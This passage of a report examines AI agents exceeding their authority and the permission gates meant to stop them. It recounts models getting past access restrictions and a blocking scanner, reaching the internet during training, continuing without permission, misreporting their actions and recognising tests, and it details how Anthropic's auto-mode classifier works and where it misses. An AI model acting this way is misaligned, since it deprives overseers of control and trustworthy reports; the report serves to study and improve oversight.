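| The surroundings, with no attacker | Information left over from another session; so much material that an early limit gets lost; a tempting item next to the task; a permitted route that takes more steps; a tool that has changed; a shift in social norms; somebody without authority who makes the action sound reasonable |
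| An attacker | A planted command; a forged policy or approval |

The researchers ran every task once with four models, at low and high reasoning effort, in three harnesses. This gave 6,864 runs, and the agents exceeded their authority in 19.2% of them. The rate ranged from 10.5% to 26.6% across the 24 combinations of model, effort and harness. Averaged over the harnesses, the results were:

| Model | Exceeded authority, low effort | Exceeded authority, high effort | Completed the task |
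|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 17.0% | 13.9% | 95.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 16.2% | 19.6% | 95.1% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 19.7% | 19.6% | 83.1% |
| GLM 5.3 | 24.1% | 23.2% | 94.8% |

More reasoning made GPT-5.6 Sol slightly better at staying within its authority and Sonnet slightly worse, with almost no effect overall. Task ability didn't predict restraint either, since GLM completed nearly as many tasks as GPT-5.6 Sol but exceeded its authority much more often.

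In 87 pairs of otherwise matching tasks, agents exceeded their authority more often under an ordinary pressure (23.5% of runs) than under a malicious one (17.6%). Developers have worked hard on making models resist planted commands, which may explain the difference. A defence that detects only attacks would miss the more common failure in these tasks.

Agents that consulted the user before finishing exceeded their authority in 14.0% of runs, compared with 21.6% for the rest. Asking may not have caused the difference, because agents that ask may be more careful in other ways. The simulated user always replied and always refused unauthorised proposals, which a busy person might not do. Some agents also asked too late. In 214 of the 313 runs where the agent both contacted the user and exceeded its authority, it made contact only after the first unauthorised action.

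Zhang and colleagues overstate their result when they write that a user who delegates five tasks can expect the agent to exceed its authority in one of them. They built the tasks from known failures and added a pressure to each one. But they may also have missed some unauthorised actions, because they counted only those listed in advance. They limited runs to five minutes and 35 turns, which excludes failures that develop over hours. Their comparisons between models and between pressures are more reliable than the overall rate. Both depend on a language model's judgement of each run, which agreed with a human reviewer's on 97 of 100 runs.

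An agent that stays within its authority on one run may not do so on the next. Agents attempted each of 30 tasks three times in every configuration. They completed 75.7% of individual runs within their authority, but completed all three runs of a task that way in only 63.6% of cases.

### OpenAI's reports on long-running models

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes the company's use of an internal model designed to work on its own for very long periods. In one test on a public benchmark, OpenAI told the model to post its results only to Slack. The model instead followed the benchmark's instructions to post them on GitHub. It got past restrictions on outside access and posted them publicly. Earlier models had given up when they met such restrictions.

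In another case, a scanner blocked the model's attempt to obtain other systems' private solutions. The model worked around the scanner and disclosed this in its comments to the user. The disclosure would help a reviewer who was reading along, but it didn't prevent the workaround.

OpenAI paused access to the model. It found that its models retained instructions less well during long runs, and that training them to retain instructions helped them stay within those instructions for longer. It also added monitoring of whole runs, then restored limited access. OpenAI reports no serious circumvention in the several weeks after that, but it gives no rates, and nobody outside the company has checked the account.

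In September 2026, OpenAI reported that its next flagship, GPT-6 Astra, stayed within its authorised scope better than GPT-5.6 Sol. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found the opposite in simulated cybersecurity tasks. According to Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns*, Astra completed an unauthorised attack in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra sometimes reasoned that an action was out of scope but took it anyway because it seemed harmless or nothing explicitly forbade it.

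Both findings may be right, since a model can improve on most tasks and get worse on one difficult kind. AISI ran its tests without OpenAI's usual safeguards, and Astra may have detected that it was in a simulation. Even so, Astra's stated reasons are direct evidence that a model can recognise a limit and still cross it.

On 28 September, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) quotes Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, as saying that the model "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorisation". In some tests, the model carried on without asking for permission or gave an inaccurate account of what it had done. Inaccurate accounts are a particular problem for staged authorisation if a person relies on the agent's report to decide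 whether to approve the next stage.

The same model had become better at finishing difficult tasks. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports Jain's view that it is still hard to keep an agent within its scope while letting it overcome obstacles. An agent that treats every refusal as an obstacle will need stricter limits enforced outside the model as it becomes more persistent.

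OpenAI also paused training of its most capable models that month, after an agent in training reached the internet when it should have been offline. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* notes that this agent ran on a different model. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that training resumed only after the company cut off the models' internet access.

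OpenAI released the next version, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November. The blogger thezvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes the company's safety report as saying that the model performed much like GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests. It was more likely to leave known obstacles out of its reports and showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested. Those signs make good test results harder to trust. РБК-Україна's *OpenAI виявила сліпу зону безпеки ШІ* reports that OpenAI acknowledged in December that fixed tests for acting without permission cover only known risks, and that models can learn to recognise them.

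Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Publishes Prompting Guidance For GPT-6.2 Astra* describes OpenAI's advice to developers on prompting the new model. The sample prompts instruct the model to make reasonable, reversible assumptions and keep working, but to check with the user before doing anything irreversible or destructive. This approach is sensible, but because it is an instruction, it still relies on the model to recognise an irreversible step and stop there.

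## Who decides at the gate: people, classifiers or fixed rules

Asking the user to approve an irreversible step helps only if the user reads the request. Coding agents ask so often that many users stop reading, which is called *approval fatigue*. A gate can instead leave the decision to a classifier, here a language model that judges each proposed step, or to a fixed rule that no approver can override. Most products combine these methods, so the practical problem is deciding which method should handle each step.

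### How often people approve

Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). This doesn't prove they are careless, because most prompts are for routine commands. If one command in a hundred were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would still approve 99%. Users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval, so they are willing to say no, though many of those rejections may be about the approach rather than safety.

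Many users have also turned off some or all permission prompts. In June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the terminal version had written a rule allowing some shell commands to run without a prompt. Most of these rules were very broad, such as one that allows any Python program. A quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips all permission checks. Without a classifier, those users would have no review.

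### The test with 1,053 dangerous commands

Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor to find out whether people notice a dangerous request. The testers knew the work as a coding study, and they worked in a test environment, not on their own projects. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Nothing dangerous ran, even if the tester approved the command. Anthropic also tested auto mode, its classifier-based alternative to manual approval, on the same commands.

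The testers caught 143 of the commands (13.6%) and auto mode caught 937 (89%). The published counts also show how far the two overlapped:

| | Tester blocked it | Tester approved it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auto mode blocked it | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Auto mode allowed it | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

Blocking every command that either the tester or the classifier objected to would have stopped 943, only six more than the classifier alone. The testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed the same.

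Anthropic was testing its own product, and some features of the design favour the classifier. The testers had nothing of their own at risk, and the commands were clearly dangerous, which makes them easier for a classifier to judge than requests that may or may not fall within the user's instructions. Anthropic also doesn't report how many harmless commands each side blocked in this test, and a reviewer that refused everything would have scored 100%. Still, these limitations are unlikely to explain all of such a large gap. Unlike the overall approval rate, the fall from 17% to 5% is also direct evidence of fatigue.

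A comparison of real sessions is weaker evidence for the same conclusion. Anthropic had a model grade the harm in sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the auto mode sessions. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

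Auto mode became the default on Anthropic's individual and team plans in August. It was the built-in starting mode on every plan by version 2.1.283, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026). Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production themselves.

### How the classifier decides

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the original design. A proposed tool call goes through these stages:

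1. Fixed rules let through tools that can't change anything, such as file searches, along with any narrow permissions the user has set. Auto mode sets aside broad permissions, such as the one for any Python program, because they would let the riskiest commands skip the classifier.
2. Edits to files inside the project also skip the classifier, since the user can review them later in version control.
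3. Everything else goes to a quick filter, which answers only "block" or "allow" and has instructions to block if in doubt.
4. If the filter blocks the call, the model looks at it again and reasons step by step before giving a final answer.
5. If the answer is still "block", the agent receives the reason and an instruction to find a safer method without working around the refusal.

Control returns to a person after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session. If the agent is running with no one to ask, the process ends.

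The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. It doesn't receive the agent's explanations, which could lead it to a bad decision, or tool output, which could contain an attacker's instructions. As a result, it can't always determine where a detail came from. If the agent proposes to cancel "job abc123" and the user never mentioned that name, the classifier can't determine whether the agent looked it up or invented it. A separate program scans tool output for hidden instructions and adds a warning before the agent reads the output.

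Auto mode has more than twenty default rules describing what to block, including production deployments, searches through stored credentials for one that works, and anything that sends internal data outside. Its classifier must then judge whether the user authorised the action. In one incident from Anthropic's log, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches" and it tried to delete branches on the shared server. Auto mode is designed to block this because the user may have meant only the copies on their own computer.

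The second look makes the classifier much less disruptive, but it also lets more dangerous actions through:

| Test set | Quick filter alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic staff | 8.5% wrongly blocked | 0.4% wrongly blocked |
| 52 real actions that went beyond the request | 6.6% missed | 17% missed |
| 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data | 1.8% missed | 5.7% missed |

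In 10,000 harmless calls, the quick filter would interrupt the agent about 850 times and the full system about 40 times. The 17% miss rate corresponds to nine misses in 52, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. This early figure also comes from when the classifier ran on the older Sonnet 4.6 model.

In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier recognised the danger but accepted weak evidence of consent. For example, it treated "clean up the PR" (a pull request, or proposed code change) as permission to overwrite the shared history. A better model may make this mistake less often, but a stored grant with exact terms, such as the release manager's approval of revision 4be91c7, removes the need to guess.

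Anthropic has since given the classifier more information, such as whether a repository is public. The safety company Apollo Research tested the classifier before and after these changes with artificial attacks, including some that Anthropic had not seen. The miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. In another outside test, by Trajectory Labs, no hidden instructions succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. But only 0.09% succeeded with permission checks switched off, so the result is due almost entirely to the models rather than the checks.

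### Independent tests

*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Code's auto mode in April on 128 scenarios that deliberately left unclear what the user had authorised. The agents took 253 actions that changed something. According to besthub.dev's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*, 93 of these (36.8%) were file edits that never reached the classifier, so any unsafe ones went through. Anthropic designed auto mode on the assumption that the serious dangers are mostly in shell commands, but an agent can often get the same result by editing a file. For example, an edit to a deployment script can change production the next time the script runs. The edit can be reversed with version control, but that doesn't help if nobody looks at it before the script takes effect.

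The results show a weakness that a better classifier wouldn't fix, because the classifier never receives these edits. The scenarios were a stress test, so the results don't show how often auto mode fails in ordinary work.

*Ajar* (2026), a comparison of defences for agents, shows how much weight auto mode gives to the user's words. The researchers used an instruction in the system prompt to make Claude Code propose tool calls they had chosen, and auto mode blocked some of them. When they put the same instruction in the user's message, auto mode allowed every call they presented. This is reasonable if the user wants the action, but riskier if the user has pasted in instructions from a website without reading them closely.

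### What studies of developers have found

*Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) examines a slower kind of review, in which people decide whether to accept code that an agent has finished. It covers 11,429 reviews of agents' pull requests by 400 people, mostly in the first half of 2025. The overall approval rate rose from 30.1% in the first half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the second half. Reviewers also left fewer comments on specific lines, averaging 1.01 per review in their earliest reviews and 0.79 in their latest.

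Approval of human-written code in the same projects fell over the same period, so reviewers weren't simply becoming more lenient. The agents' changes weren't getting smaller either. Yu and colleagues think habituation is the best explanation, because people who had merely learned to trust the agents would have kept inspecting the code just as closely. But the agents received updates during those months, and better code would also get more approvals and fewer comments. The study didn't measure code quality, so it can't show which explanation is right.

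Developers who review code carefully don't necessarily review permission requests carefully. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers about seven types of agent action, such as running destructive commands and reading secrets, and found that 64% often approved at least one type without close review. The figure was 61% among developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the code and 67% among the rest, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

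Developers who knew about the risks weren't more careful either. Of those who had heard of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved something without close review, compared with 43% of those who hadn't. The difference remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how much people used agents, which matters because heavy users may both hear about more problems and approve more requests. Training that consists mainly of warnings therefore seems unlikely to help much. Developers who inspected the exact changes to the code were less likely to approve four of the seven types of action without close review, perhaps because they had something concrete to check.

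Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 practitioners and surveyed 115 more, 107 of whom answered the questions about permissions. Of those 107, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skim them and 20.6% said they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. These are self-reports, and Anthropic's experiment suggests they may overstate how careful people are. However, 76.6% said they pay closer attention to requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges. A gate that interrupts people only for such steps would fit how they already divide their attention.

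*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) collected 290 public reports of agents misusing files, 158 of which involved confirmed harm. Problems with user review contributed to 105 of the 290. In 80 of these, the user had let actions run without approving each one, and in 31 the approval prompt didn't give enough information for a sensible decision (a few reports involved both). For instance, a request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine but doesn't show what the script will do.

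The model's mistakes contributed to the failures in 168 reports and weaknesses in the surrounding software to those in 218, so inattentive users were often only part of the problem. Public reports can't show how often these failures happen, because people don't report sessions in which nothing goes wrong.

### When users write their own rules

Standing rules might solve the problem, because the user decides once, with time to think. Yan (2026) tested this in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* with 113 people who didn't work in software. Each supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions. Eleven were necessary for the day's tasks, and the other seven were overreach, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages.

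The first group approved each action themselves. For the second, a model approved some actions and referred the rest to the participant. The third group set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing, deleting, and reading private information.

| | Approve every action | Model refers some actions | User's own rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overreach blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
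| Prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Time spent, including setting rules | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

The rules did badly because most of them left the decision for later. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, then approved two thirds of the overreach they were asked about. No task required private information, so "never" would have been the ideal rule for it, but only 10 of the 35 participants chose that. Participants couldn't know what the tasks would require when they set the rule, so wanting to decide later was understandable.

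In the second group, the model referred all seven overreach actions to the participants, but they approved 46% of them. Accurate detection therefore doesn't help much if the classifier only asks someone who often approves. Auto mode blocks first, which may be as important as its accuracy.

Some of these approvals may not have been mistakes, since a participant might have wanted the $12 travel insurance the agent offered to buy. The study was also a simulation with no real money. Some participants joined the third group in a later round of recruitment that wasn't random, but the main result was similar without them. After correction for multiple comparisons, the user's own rules still differed reliably from approving every action, but not from model review.

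### Remedies and their costs

The simplest remedy is to ask less often. A classifier or an isolated workspace can reduce the number of prompts, which makes users more likely to pay attention to those that remain. However, nobody reads the steps that go through without a prompt. Salerno and colleagues warn against treating repeated approval as a preference, because it may come from fatigue or a deadline. This makes it risky to approve requests automatically based on users' past clicks. Yan suggests a safer version, in which the software detects a pattern, such as repeated messages to one colleague, and proposes a narrow rule for the user to confirm.

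Users can also approve actions as a group. They can approve a whole plan before it runs, but nobody knows the results at that point. YoloFS, a system by Zhong and colleagues, lets the agent work on files as usual but holds its changes separately until the user has reviewed the combined result and accepted or rejected it. The agent can also see what each command changed and undo it. In 8 of 11 tasks with hidden harmful side effects, agents noticed the damage and reversed it themselves. In the other three, the user could still reject the changes. On 112 routine tasks, agents succeeded about 99% of the time, as often as without the system, and users had fewer requests to answer.

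YoloFS can't take back a secret that an agent has read, so it asks for approval when the agent tries to access a sensitive file. A large batch of changes can also be hard to review. More than half of the developers in Wu and colleagues' survey had difficulty with large changes or changes across several files. A careless click on a grouped approval accepts everything in the group, so organisations should keep production releases out of batches of routine edits.

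Another remedy is to tell the user more clearly what will happen. Trusted approval screens can show the exact recipient or amount, and Salerno and colleagues recommend also showing whether the action can be undone, and how. This adds work for the software, which has to determine the effect, and for the user, who has to read it. More text isn't always better, since 42.1% of respondents in the same survey said they sometimes skip an agent's reasoning because they lack time, are tired or have too much information.

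Refusals need to be clear too. After one interviewee turned down several requests from Codex, it stopped asking and carried on another way, and he couldn't tell whether it was still complying with his refusals. A prompt could let the user choose between "don't use this command" and "don't do this by any method", and the gate could then enforce the second choice against every tool.

A few actions are better handled by a fixed rule than by a case-by-case decision. Auto mode has *hard denies* for actions such as sending code or secrets to an outside service, which the classifier is designed never to approve. To go ahead, the user has to leave auto mode or run the command personally. Organisations can add their own hard denies. Some of these rules would have support, since 61.7% of the practitioners in Salerno and colleagues' survey said they would never give an agent access to sensitive data,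 and 56.1% said the same about full administrator rights.

Fixed rules avoid reviewer fatigue, but they can block useful work. In Yan's study, "never" rules stopped 11 actions that the tasks required. Fixed rules also work only if the system recognises the forbidden action. Yan built a program that uses a language model to sort tools into categories. In a simulated test of "never" rules, it missed 14% of the tools it should have blocked and wrongly blocked 4% of the others. Sending uncertain cases to the user reduced the misses to 11% but raised the wrongful blocks to 7%. A rule such as "never publish a revision that failed its tests" is more reliable, because it covers a well-defined effect and the service that publishes revisions can enforce it. Even that rule needs an emergency procedure in case the test service breaks.

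### When asking is worth the cost

A simple calculation can help to decide which steps deserve a prompt. Let p be the probability that the step is bad, L the loss if it runs, c the chance that the reviewer catches it, and C the cost of asking. Compared with letting the step run, asking is worthwhile if

p × L × c > C.

The catch rates in this example come from Anthropic's experiment, but the other numbers are assumptions. Suppose 1% of steps of a certain kind are bad, and each bad step causes a loss of $5,000. The expected loss per step is 0.01 × $5,000 = $50, and a reviewer who catches 13.6% of bad steps saves an average of $6.80 per step. If each bad step causes a loss of $500 instead, the expected loss is $5 and the average saving is $0.68.

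| Reviewer | Catch rate | Saved per step, $5,000 loss | Saved per step, $500 loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person, average | 13.6% | $6.80 | $0.68 |
| Person, after 50 or more prompts | 5% | $2.50 | $0.25 |
| Classifier | 89% | $44.50 | $4.45 |

If a prompt takes a minute of a developer's time at $120 an hour, C is $2. Asking the average person is then worthwhile for losses above about $1,470, which includes the $5,000 loss but not the $500 one. Asking the tired reviewer is barely worthwhile even for the $5,000 loss. Each unnecessary prompt takes up a minute and also makes the reviewer less likely to catch a later mistake.

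The classifier is worth using in both cases. If it wrongly blocks 0.4% of harmless steps and each wrong block costs $2 of somebody's time, that adds less than a cent per step, plus the small cost of running the model.

Asking a person as well as the classifier adds little. In the experiment, testers caught only 6 of the 1,053 commands that the classifier had missed, so the extra prompt would save about $50 × 6/1,053 = $0.28 per step. At $2 per prompt, it would be worthwhile only if the potential loss exceeded about $35,000. But those testers saw the dangerous command among many routine ones. A release manager who gets one request a day, with the revision and test results on the screen, may do far better, and also has information that the classifier lacks, such as a promise to a customer not to change anything this week.

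The catch rates are the weakest part of the calculation, because they come from clearly dangerous commands and would probably be lower for subtle ones. The probability of a bad step is also usually a guess, and some losses, such as the disclosure of medical records, don't have a sensible price. The comparison is still useful for finding prompts that are almost certainly a waste of attention.

When a prompt has little value, the team can still forbid the step or make it less harmful when it goes wrong, rather than let it run unchecked. If a trial release to a few customers reduced the loss from $5,000 to $500, the expected loss would fall by $45 per step, slightly more than the classifier saves and more than six times what the average human reviewer saves.
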